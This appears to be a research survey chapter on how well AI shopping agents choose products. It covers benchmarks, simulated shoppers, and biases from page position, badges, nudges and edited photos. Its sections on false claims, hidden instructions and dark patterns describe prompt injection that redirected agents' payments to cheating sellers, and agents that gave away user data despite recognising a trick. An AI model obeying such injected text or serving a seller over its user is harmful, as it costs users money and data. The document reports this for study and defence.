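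Visa sells payment services for shopping agents, so it has an interest in the results. It gains if people see agents as promising, and also if they think agents need a trusted company to handle the money. These incentives don't clearly favor a high or low pass rate. The test covers only the choice of product, though Visa plans to add checkout and payment.

### Other benchmarks from 2026

Researchers at online shops have built larger tests, mostly with models from the first half of the year. Du, Li and Zhang (2026), at the shopping company Shopee, built *EComAgentBench* to find out which requirement an agent missed. They wrote 662 tasks around a catalogue of 3.7 million real Amazon products. They split each shopper's requirements between the opening request, a profile that the agent had to look up, and answers that it could get only by asking. The agent had up to 100 steps to recommend one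 product. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, got 57.1% of the tasks right, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 47.0% and Kimi K2.6 with 46.4%.

*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on putting together whole baskets, such as the parts for a gaming computer or a group meal. Its 291 tasks state the requirements at the outset, so the agent does not have to draw them out. The difficulty comes from choosing items that work together, staying within a budget that includes delivery, and finding the best permitted combination of five or six coupons, some of which are decoys. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 61.2%.

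*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (September 2026) tested eight publicly downloadable models on 100 shopping trials each and counted how often the cart held exactly the right items.

| Test | Date | Size | Models | Success rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | November 2026 | 15 scenarios, three attempts each | 22 | 28.9–82.2% | Every requirement uncovered, then the right decision to buy or not |
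| Du and colleagues | June 2026 | 662 tasks | 7 | 19.5–57.1% | One product that meets every requirement |
| Li and colleagues | August 2026 | 291 tasks | 11, each in two settings | 3.1–61.2% | A suitable basket, within budget, with the best coupons and a clear, accurate summary |
| *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents* | September 2026 | 100 trials per model | 8 | 30–57% | Exactly the right cart |

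The rows are not comparable because the tasks and pass rules differ. Companies have also released stronger models since most of these tests. The 82% in Visa's test is probably the best guide to what a leading agent could do in late 2026.

All four tests mark each task as all or nothing, which affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. In Du and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 met 81.0% of the individual requirements and Opus 4.6 met 76.6%, yet Opus got more tasks entirely right. GPT-5.4 might therefore better serve someone who would be happy with a laptop that has nine of ten desired features, while Opus is the better choice for someone who needs all ten.

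The strict rule can also count a good purchase as a failure. In Li and colleagues' test, 76.6% of the baskets chosen by Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning suited the request, and 75.9% passed the checks on budget and coupons. Its overall score was only 11.3% because just 19.6% of its answers met the standard for presenting the plan. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning scored 83.8% on suitability and 83.8% on the budget and coupon checks, so its basket must have met both standards in at least 67.6% of tasks.

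Extended reasoning made a large difference to most models. Without it, GPT-5.5's score fell from 61.2% to 14.4%, mainly because it found the best coupons in only 39.2% of tasks, down from 94.2%. Reasoning takes time and computing power, so an operator has a reason to limit it. A user may therefore know which model runs an agent without knowing how well it shops.

Most of these tests use a fixed catalogue or a simulated shop. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that later studies on live sites found agents completing far fewer web tasks than earlier results had suggested. The websites cause part of this drop. A shop may block the agent or fail to list a laptop's battery life, and the benchmark counts the result against the agent.

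### Where the choices go wrong

Misread constraints are the easiest failures to find, since the agent had the information and did not use it properly. In Du and colleagues' test, implied requirements reduced accuracy the most. A shopper who mentions a daily train journey, for example, is implying that a laptop should be light. Average accuracy across the seven models was 51.8% when the request implied at most one requirement, and 27.2% when it implied three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect. Models also had trouble meeting requirements in the profiles. Almost every model opened the profiles, but GPT-5.4 met only 69.8% of the requirements it found there, compared with 88.1% of those in the request.

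Some agents never ask the question that would have revealed a requirement. In Wahba's example from the Visa test, the question is whether a television is compatible with games. Du and colleagues found that Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 searched at length and questioned the shopper in only 10–20% of tasks, usually late. GPT-5.4 asked in every task, almost immediately, but it met 70.9% of the requirements that only a question could reveal, little better than Opus's 68.6%. This suggests that telling agents to ask more would not be enough, because an agent that asks before seeing how the products differ can easily ask the wrong question.

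These benchmarks all test unstated preferences, but none tests a preference that the person has not yet formed. Visa introduces its test by pointing out that consumers often don't know what they want, but its simulated customers had a complete list of requirements from the start. Du and colleagues fixed the correct answer in code before they generated any text. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for conversational shopping, the shopper has hidden constraints and a plan for disclosing them. Someone who discovers that they hate glossy screens only after comparing several laptops has no such list, so a benchmark has no correct answer to score the agent against. For purchases of this kind, the published success rates are probably too optimistic. *RealWorldShop* at least instructs its agent to record why the shopper rejected a product and to drop candidates that no longer fit, which would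 help with someone who changes their mind.

The agent can also be wrong about the item. In Du and colleagues' study, models did worst on requirements that depended on customer reviews, such as whether a charger works with the phone both upright and flat. The best model met about two-thirds of these and the worst about one-third. The researchers examined 376 failures in which the agent had still recommended a product. In most of them, the agent lacked the relevant fact rather than misreading it. It had no review text for the product in 190 cases, usually because its search found none. It had some review text in another 104, but the text contained evidence that would have settled the question in only 28 of those.

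Two of the eight downloadable models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-30B, made up product attributes much more often than the rest. Mistakes about price are easier to check, and Li and colleagues recomputed every total the agents reported. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 reported prices, discounts and the final bill completely and correctly in 90.4% of tasks, and MiniMax-M3 did so in 68.0%. These errors matter even if the basket is right, because a person asked to approve a purchase usually relies on the agent's summary.

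Agents can also act too slowly and fail to choose, which wastes the shopper's time, or act too readily and buy too much, which also spends the shopper's money. Opus 4.6 finished only 84.6% of Du and colleagues' tasks, and often used up its steps searching. Among the downloadable models, Qwen3-30B made the fewest tool calls and often ran out of turns, while Qwen3.5-35B found most of what the shopper wanted but also put unwanted items in the cart.

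### Simulated shoppers and real people

Visa's simulated customers were AI agents, and Du and colleagues' simulated shoppers gave scripted answers when a question contained certain keywords. Researchers use such substitutes because hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. The results are informative only if the agents being tested do about as well with real people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customer and had 31 language models play the same role. The agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases, so any difference came from the customer.

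The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulators' behaviour. A real customer typically asks for help with a return and gives a first name, while a simulated one gives a full name, an email address and an order number at once. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns and 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. People also complained when the agent made a mistake, whereas simulators tended to change the subject politely.

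Better models were not reliably better at simulating users. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users did not close the gap either, and a more detailed prompt meant to fix the behaviour made the overall match worse.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using the shop orders from the same benchmark. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, so researchers cannot correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulators were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so researchers who rely on them could miss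 that an agent serves these speakers badly.

Both studies concern customer service, and a customer who wants a refund has a clearer goal than most shoppers. Zhou and colleagues' participants were also following instructions, so even the 63.6% figure comes from people who had no money at stake and no preferences of their own to discover. Visa had its simulated customers hold information back, which avoided one common distortion. But if they were as patient and cooperative as other simulators, the same agents would do worse with the public.

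### Good scores and satisfied people

Even with real customers, an automatic score may not match their own judgment of whether the agent succeeded. Zhou and colleagues asked participants for that judgment and compared it with the benchmark's score, which depends only on the final state of the database. Participants judged 70.6% of the official failures to be successes, and 33% of the official successes to be failures or only partial successes. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, so a benchmark's overall success rate can be plausible even when many individual conversations are scored wrongly.

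A correct choice can also come from a poor process. Opus 4.6 asked the shopper a question in no more than about a fifth of Du and colleagues' tasks, yet its recommendations met 68.6% of the requirements that only a question could reveal. Most of these matches must have come from tasks where it never asked. The product that met the visible requirements often happened to meet the hidden ones too. The same procedure could produce a bad result for a shopper with more unusual needs, and a test of only the final product would miss this risk. Lin and colleagues list assessing an agent's whole sequence of steps among the field's unresolved problems.

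Conventional recommenders have an older version of this problem. Researchers usually test them offline, by hiding a person's latest purchase and checking how high the system ranks it. Sun argues that these scores correlate weakly or even negatively with the results of live experiments and with users' satisfaction. One reason is that people could choose only from the options they saw. If someone bought a mediocre laptop because it was at the top of the page, a system loses points for ranking a better one first.

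In the ranking study by Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, each pipeline ordered ten products, of which one was the person's real next purchase and nine were random items from the same category. The score measures how well a pipeline predicts the purchase, so any of the other nine counts as wrong even if the person would have liked it more.

### Agents against conventional rankers

A live experiment avoids many of these problems by randomly assigning real users to one of two systems. Several companies have run such experiments on recommenders that use language models, but their trials did not compare an agent that chooses for users with a list they choose from, which is the comparison a user would care about.

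*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* comes fairly close to testing whether an agent chooses what the person wanted, although people still picked the homes themselves. In this 2026 trial, a property-search chatbot either showed homes in the order its retrieval system returned them or had a language model re-rank them first. Over more than 200,000 recommendations, re-ranking raised the number of scheduled visits by 4.8%. A visit takes much more time than a click, so it is better evidence of interest. Re-ranking also added an average of 4.2 seconds of waiting and raised running costs by about 7%. The baseline had no second ranking stage, so the result does not show that a language model beats a well-tuned conventional ranker.

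The live test of *SR-Agent*, which showed gains, comes closest to comparing an agent with a conventional system, because the control group did not get the agent's changes to the ranking. But that agent improves the list people see and does not choose for them.

Conventional systems are improving too. *UGR* (2026) describes a new ranking model for home-page recommendations on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The model doesn't plan or use tools. In a trial of more than two weeks on at least 5% of the traffic, it raised the number of transactions by 3.29% and sales value by 2.10%, and added only 12 milliseconds to the response time. The trials started from different baselines, so their gains are weak evidence of which approach is better, but the delays differ by a factor of 350.

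Delay and cost are the main reasons to keep conventional ranking for stable, very frequent tasks. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo measured both for seven pipelines built on GPT-5 mini. For typical users, a single call to the model took 14.5 seconds and cost about $0.002. Pipelines with a planner, three rankers and an arbitrator took 38 to 45 seconds and cost $0.011 to $0.012, but did not rank meaningfully better. At 100 million requests a day, the single call would cost about $217,000 daily and the most expensive pipeline about $1.2 million. Models have since become faster and cheaper, but a feed that has to refresh in a fraction of a second leaves little time for several calls in a row.

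Extra steps can also make the ranking worse. When Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo added a critic to review the first ranking, nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality, fell by 3.8% for typical users, and the cost almost quadrupled. The critic had no outside information, so it sometimes led the ranker to change a correct answer. For users with very varied histories, a planner with several rankers raised the same score by 2.5%. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo conclude that a platform should send only the difficult cases to agents.

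Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, tested a large recommendation model for local advertising in September 2026. According to *OneLatent* (2026), the model prepares candidates in advance and the live system reads them from storage, so people don't have to wait for the model. Advertising spend rose by 5.2%, which is good for the platform but only weak evidence about what viewers wanted.

Conventional ranking also suits a home page because the page gets an enormous amount of feedback, each mistake wastes only a moment of the user's time, and requests change little from day to day. By contrast, people buy a work laptop only once every few years, and their past clicks barely reflect what they need. Few would mind waiting a minute for a better choice. An agent can help most with a purchase like this, but a wrong choice also does the most harm, and the best agents in Visa's test still failed almost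 one run in five.

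## What sways an agent's choice besides the merits of the options?

Many failures in shopping tests come from requirements the agent misread or never asked about. But an agent can understand a request and still buy the worse of two laptops because it was higher on the page, carried a badge or had a better photograph. Shops and sellers control these details, so they can exploit any effect on the agent.

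The effect of a product's position is hard to measure in a real shop. Shops usually put popular products near the top, so an agent that keeps choosing the first result may be choosing good products. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, researchers have to change the order of the products.

### A mock shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied how agents choose products in a simulated shop called ACES. Its results page shows eight products in two rows of four, with their photographs, titles, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The listings come from Amazon and cover eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent gets a screenshot of the page, is told to pick a good product for a typical person with no particular requirements, and puts one product in the cart. It can't open product pages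 or search further, so the experiment tests only the final choice.

For the main experiment, the researchers generated 500 pages per category. On each page they shuffled the eight products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts. They put a "Sponsored" label on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" badge on one of the others, and a low-stock warning on another. They assigned the badges at random, so any extra sales came from the badge and not from the product's quality.

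The main results are for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers ran without extended reasoning in August and September 2025. The companies behind all three have since released much stronger models, so the exact figures are out of date.

Allouah and colleagues also checked whether agents could find the best product when only one answer was correct. If the instruction named a budget, a colour or a brand, the newer models almost never failed. The researchers then showed agents eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated. An agent choosing at random would miss that product 87.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, missed a 1% discount in 63.7% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 0.5% and GPT-4.1 in 9.3%. Small differences in rating were harder. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher,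 GPT-4o missed it in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none.

Some of the models' explanations showed that the models had missed the difference. In others, the model identified a lower price but dismissed it as a display error, or preferred the "standard" price. These mistakes cost the buyer little, since 1% of a $900 laptop is $9. But they show that a small advantage may not decide the choice, so other factors can influence it.

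### Position on the page

To separate the influences, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for studying choices. It gives every product a score V:

V = position + badges + a · ln(price) + b · rating + c · ln(reviews) + appeal of the product itself

The chance that the agent picks product j from the eight on the page is then

P(j) = exp(V_j) / (exp(V_1) + … + exp(V_8))

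Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that best match the agent's choices across about 4,000 pages. A position effect is a change in how often an agent picks an option that comes only from where the option appears. If there were none, each of eight identical products would have a 12.5% chance. The fitted coefficients imply these chances instead:

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
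|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

All three models favoured the top row but differed in which columns they favoured. GPT-4.1 chose the top left product three times as often as the product next to it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 mostly chose from the middle of the top row. A shop therefore can't identify one best position for all agents.

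The same coefficients can be used to express the effect of position as a change in price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and each unit of ln(price) subtracts 1.623. A seller who moves from the bottom row to the top could therefore multiply the price by exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.13 and keep the same chance of a sale. That is a 113% increase, compared with 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini. These figures are useful for comparing the strength of different influences but are poor guides to pricing. About two-thirds of the random price changes in the experiment were between −26% and +35%, so a doubling is well outside most of the data.

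### Badges

The "Overall Pick" badge had a coefficient of 1.060 for Claude Sonnet 4, which means it multiplies the odds that the agent picks a product by exp(1.060) = 2.89. If the agent picks a product 10% of the time without the badge, it would pick that product 24.3% of the time with the badge. From the same 10% baseline, the badge would raise the figure to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

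The "Sponsored" label had the opposite effect, reducing a 10% chance to 8.9%, 8.0% and 7.9% respectively. Advertising to agents can still be worthwhile, because sponsored products usually get a better position as well. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving to the top row multiplies the odds by 3.40 and the label multiplies them by 0.87, so a product with both is still much more likely to be chosen. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancel out. The low-stock warning had little or no effect on Claude and GPT-4.1, and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the product.

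Following a badge can be reasonable. In a real shop, an "Overall Pick" may reflect low return rates or good reviews, and the agent could not know that it was assigned at random here. The same is true to some extent of a high position. But the shop decides which products get badges and high positions, and it may choose them to increase its own sales. An agent that relies heavily on these signals lets the shop make much of the decision.

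### Changing the instruction or removing the pictures

Allouah and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of adding a sentence that told the agent to ignore position. In a further version, they also told the agent that the user was sensitive to price. The table shows how much the top row and the badge multiplied a product's odds of being chosen under each instruction, where 1 means no effect.

| Influence and instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
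|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, ordinary instruction | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Top row, "ignore position" | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Top row, "ignore position" and price-sensitive user | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Overall Pick, ordinary instruction | 2.7 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Overall Pick, "ignore position" | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Overall Pick, "ignore position" and price-sensitive user | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Telling the agent to ignore position barely helped. Mentioning price worked better and almost eliminated the effect of the badge, probably because an agent with a definite criterion relies less on hints about what a typical person would like. Users may therefore do better to state what matters to them than to warn the agent about bias.

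The researchers also replaced the web page with a text-only list of the same product data. Position still affected the agents' choices: Claude Sonnet 4 had 7.5 times higher odds of picking a product in first place than in last place, and GPT-4.1 had 2.9 times higher odds, while Gemini favoured third place. The badge's effect became much stronger, raising a product's chance of being picked from 10% to between 55.6% and 72.7%, depending on the model. In the comparison of routes into online shops, structured access made agents faster and cheaper, but these results give no reason to expect that it makes them less biased.

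### Persuasive messages, and how people compare

ACES had no human participants, so it can't show whether agents are easier to sway than people. Research on nudges comes closer to answering that question. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any option or changing the price much. In an early experiment, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave language models a table of options with several attributes. Default options, suggestions and highlighting influenced the models' choices much more than people's. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human choices, changed what they chose but did not remove this sensitivity.

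Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested this in a simulated shop. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. Software altered the pages before the agent saw them, for example by adding that a product was a best seller or a top pick of the review site Wirecutter. The study covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people also chose between the same 50 pairs of products.

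The table shows the change in the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points, for some of the models. In the last column, the two products had the same price and rating.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Persuasive message | Message, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
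| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model, almost always bought whatever it saw first. The larger models mostly followed ratings, then prices. When both were equal, they turned to the messages, and a single sentence moved GPT-5's choice by 53 points. Tab order also mattered more when the ratings were equal, and most models then favoured the product they saw second.

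Among the human figures, only the effect of the messages was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study gives a rough idea of people's sensitivity, not a precise ratio. The 9.9 points for people also can't be compared with the figures in the last column, because people never faced pairs with equal prices and ratings. In the conditions that people and models both faced, people's sensitivity averaged about 7 points across all four influences, compared with about 13 for the least sensitive model.

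Greater sensitivity doesn't always make an agent's choices worse. Choosing the better rated of two similar products is sensible, and "buy one, get one free", one of the messages that swayed agents most, saves money for someone who needs two. But Cherep and colleagues found that even small differences in rating or price could determine the choice, and that larger differences had little additional effect. An agent that chooses this way could reject a much cheaper laptop because its rating is 0.1 stars lower.

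They also tested whether information about the user changed the agent's choices. If the profile described a user who distrusted expert recommendations, the messages lost almost all their effect. If the user valued expert recommendations highly, the agent followed the message nearly every time and mostly disregarded price and rating. A stated preference can therefore protect a user from one kind of influence and expose them to another. Someone who says they trust experts probably means real experts, but any seller can claim that experts recommend a product.

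In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026), Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. Each of 3,600 agents bought six groceries, choosing between two products for each. In one group the shop had preselected a product, and in another it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. A control group saw neither. The researchers varied which product was favoured so that an agent unaffected by the nudge would pick the favoured one half the time.

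Agents without extended reasoning kept the preselected product 92% of the time and chose the one with high satisfaction 96% of the time. With extended reasoning, the figures were 86% and 98%, so reasoning weakened the first nudge and slightly strengthened the second. Some models differed widely from these averages. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product in 84% of cases without extended reasoning and 48% with it, which is what chance would produce. Halimeh and colleagues, who repeated a 2021 experiment with agents in place of people, report that the agents responded more strongly than the people had.

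The result for preselected products is more worrying than the one for satisfaction scores, because a ticked box shows only what the shop would like to sell, while a score gives some information about the product. However, the agents had no instructions about what to prefer, so keeping the shop's choice did their users little harm. The study doesn't show whether an agent would keep a preselected product that its user had given it a reason to reject. It also doesn't measure the effect of position, because the researchers randomised the order to cancel it. Whether the models of 2026 still favour the top row remains open.

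### How sellers can write and photograph for agents

Sellers can use these tendencies without saying anything false. In another ACES experiment, Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite the title of one randomly selected product in each category. They gave the agent the shop page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and told it not to invent anything. They then reran the same 200 shuffled pages with the new title.

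The new title raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made no significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of category and model, but a few gains were large. One mousepad's title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector". The new version moved the size, the material and the words "Non-Slip Waterproof" towards the front, and the mousepad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1.

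Each seller tried only one new title, and no competitor responded. The gains could be larger if a seller kept trying new titles, but they might disappear once everyone did the same. A better title can also help the buyer, since an agent that learns early that a mousepad is waterproof may make a better choice. But the product did not change, so purchases before the title change, after it, or both must have depended on wording as well as quality.

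Photographs offer sellers a similar opportunity. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) started with ordinary pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. An image model altered features such as the lighting, background and framing while keeping the subject recognisable. In the researchers' own method, three AI judges compare two edited versions of a picture in both orders, and the procedure discards any judgment that changes with the order. Another model then uses the judges' comments to revise the losing version, and the process repeats until neither version has a clear advantage.

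The researchers tested nine leading models on the edited pictures. The edits significantly increased how often the models chose the subject, and even a single request to make the picture more appealing had an effect. The edited pictures also swayed 154 human participants, so agents partly share this weakness with people. But a seller can run thousands of trials on a model in an afternoon without recruiting anyone.

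Product pictures may also mislead an agent in ways that a text check would miss. For example, photographing a laptop on a tidy desk in soft light, rather than on a plain white background, may make it more appealing without changing its battery. *Who Are We Recommending To?* compares the likely contest for agents' attention to search engine optimisation, in which websites adjust their pages to rank higher, and expects some sellers to inflate the machine-readable data about their products as well.

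### Markets where the seller also has an agent

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market in which agents act for both customers and businesses. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

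The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. They set the value at twice the average price of the requested items. For a meal that costs $12 on average, a restaurant that meets every requirement for $11 gives a utility of 24 − 11 = 13. A restaurant that charges $9 but has no outdoor seating, when the customer asked for it, gives −9.

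When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced total utility in the restaurant market by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, so they did not compare more options than a person would have the patience for, as people often hope an agent will.

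One reason may be that the agents usually took the first offer they received. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was about 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors. Taking the first acceptable offer does no harm if later ones are no better, but an agent that doesn't wait can't find out whether they are. If real markets worked like this, a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

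By contrast, a business's position in the search results made almost no difference to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This seems to contradict ACES, where position clearly affected GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, an ACES agent chooses directly from the page, while a marketplace agent uses a list of three businesses to start conversations and chooses later, when the offers arrive. Order may still influence the marketplace agent, but at the point where it decides. A marketplace could hold back all offers and release them together, but the order in which it listed them might then matter, which the experiments did not test.

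### False claims and hidden instructions

The researchers also gave some businesses in the simulated market deceptive descriptions, with invented awards, made-up customer reviews or false warnings about competitors. Other descriptions used prompt injection, an attack in which hidden instructions are written to look like commands from the agent's own system. This can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one text, and has no completely reliable way to tell which parts it should obey.

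The results varied greatly by model. The tactics barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but Gemini was vulnerable to the more forceful hidden instructions when choosing restaurants. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the cheating business. The open models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and invented popularity.

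The more capable models generally resisted the attacks better. But a test like this covers only the attacks its designers thought of, while a real attacker can keep trying until one works. Anyone can download and run an open model, so some shoppers will probably keep using agents that a simple trick can fool.

### Deceptive page design

A website can also mislead through design tricks known as dark patterns. Common examples are a pre-ticked box for expensive delivery, a false countdown or a question phrased so that "yes" means "no". Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, collected 100 examples from real websites and generated 600 more. In every task the agent had a clear goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and could reach it without falling for the trick.

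On the generated websites, the tricks worked on agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, depending on the agent, and on people in 31.0%. On the real websites, the rates were similar, at 55.0% to 71.4% for agents and 33.4% for people. When the researchers removed the tricks from the generated pages, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and never made the unwanted choice, so the pages themselves were not too difficult for them.

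The gap between agents and people depends on the trick. Claims about what other customers were buying or saying misled GPT-5 in 88.6% of attempts and people in 17.7%. But when a site quietly added something to the order, people missed it 54.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5 and 50.0% for an agent built on OpenAI's o3. An agent would therefore be a poor replacement for a shopper who is sceptical of claims about other customers, but might do about as well as one who overlooks added items.

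The tricks worked more often on larger models, with the success rate rising from 38.5% to 73.7% as one family of open models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. More reasoning also raised the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37.6% to 71.2%. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. That may be partly right, but the weakest models also completed far fewer tasks (only 11.7% for the smallest), so they may have failed before reaching some of the tricks.

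Their air fryer example does support the conclusion. A pop-up urged the agent to buy one model before it sold out. With little reasoning, Gemini closed the pop-up as ordinary marketing and later chose a different fryer. It also closed the pop-up when it reasoned much more, but then referred to it again while comparing the products and treated it as a possible sign of quality. Halimeh and colleagues later found similarly that reasoning can strengthen the influence of claims about other customers.

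Having a person approve an agent's actions does not guarantee protection against deceptive design. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of deceptive design on agents, on people, and on people supervising an agent. Agents often failed to recognise the deception, and when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. People fell for it out of habit or haste, and having them supervise an agent introduced further weaknesses.

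### How well defences work

Cuvin and colleagues tested two defences on the generated websites. The simpler one explains dark patterns in the agent's instructions, with examples, and tells the agent to avoid them. This reduced the success of dark patterns by 12% on average. The other uses a second language model to inspect each page and warn the agent about suspicious elements, which reduced their success by 28.6%. Agents completed 23.4% of tasks correctly without a defence, 42.6% with the instructions and 58.3% with the second model. People completed 81.0% correctly without help.

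Both defences worked best against obvious pressure, such as countdowns. Misleading wording was harder to counter, and the second model did worse against it than the simple instructions. Tricks that take several steps to undo also remained difficult, even after the agent was warned. In some cases the agent correctly described a question as a deceptive double negative, but then chose the wrong answer and gave away the user's data.

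To counter the effect of edited photographs, Cherep and colleagues tried to make the competing pictures alike in background and similar features before the agent compared them. This reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Their check for inconsistent judges also suggests a possible remedy for position effects. An agent could compare two laptops twice, in opposite orders, and look more closely if the answer changed. This would require twice as many comparisons and would not reduce the effect of badges, which stay with the product in either order.

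Halimeh and colleagues propose that the agent recheck important actions against the user's criteria before taking them. This should catch an added insurance policy or a laptop over the budget. It is less likely to help when two laptops both meet the criteria, which is when position and persuasive messages can influence the choice most. Halimeh and colleagues also suggest that shops label preselected options and popularity badges in the page's code so that agents can discount them. Shops that set out to deceive have the least reason to add these labels, though honest shops might agree to do so.

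### When many buyers use the same few models

These influences become a different problem when millions of people delegate their purchases to a handful of models, because the same tendency then affects all of those purchases rather than just one.

Allouah and colleagues measured how concentrated agents' choices would be. They generated 1,000 pages per category, keeping the real prices and ratings and shuffling only the products' positions. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. The Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers got no purchases. If everyone relied on agents like these, a product that a minority of buyers still wanted could disappear from the market.

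The experiment probably overstates this danger for purchases that people care about. Every agent was told to buy for a typical person, but real users would mention a budget, a size or a favourite brand, and the other studies found that such preferences change an agent's choice drastically. The concentration is more realistic for products like toothpaste and staplers, where many people would name only the product and leave the rest to the agent.

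Concentration of sales could also reinforce itself. In ACES, doubling a product's reviews raised its odds of selection by a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and by two-thirds with GPT-4.1. If more sales bring more reviews, an early lead could keep growing, even if it began with a good position on the page. Human shoppers also favor popular products, but their reasons and mistakes vary more from person to person.

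Updates to a model can then shift sales across a market. During the ACES study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the same products. The model's most frequent choices of office lamp and toilet paper both changed, and one Fitbit watch's share of the model's choices fell by 25.1 percentage points. The preview version had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, whereas the official release favoured those in the top row. If 40% of watch buyers used this model, the seller would lose about 10% of all sales in the category (0.40 × 25.1), without any change in the watch, its price or what people wanted.

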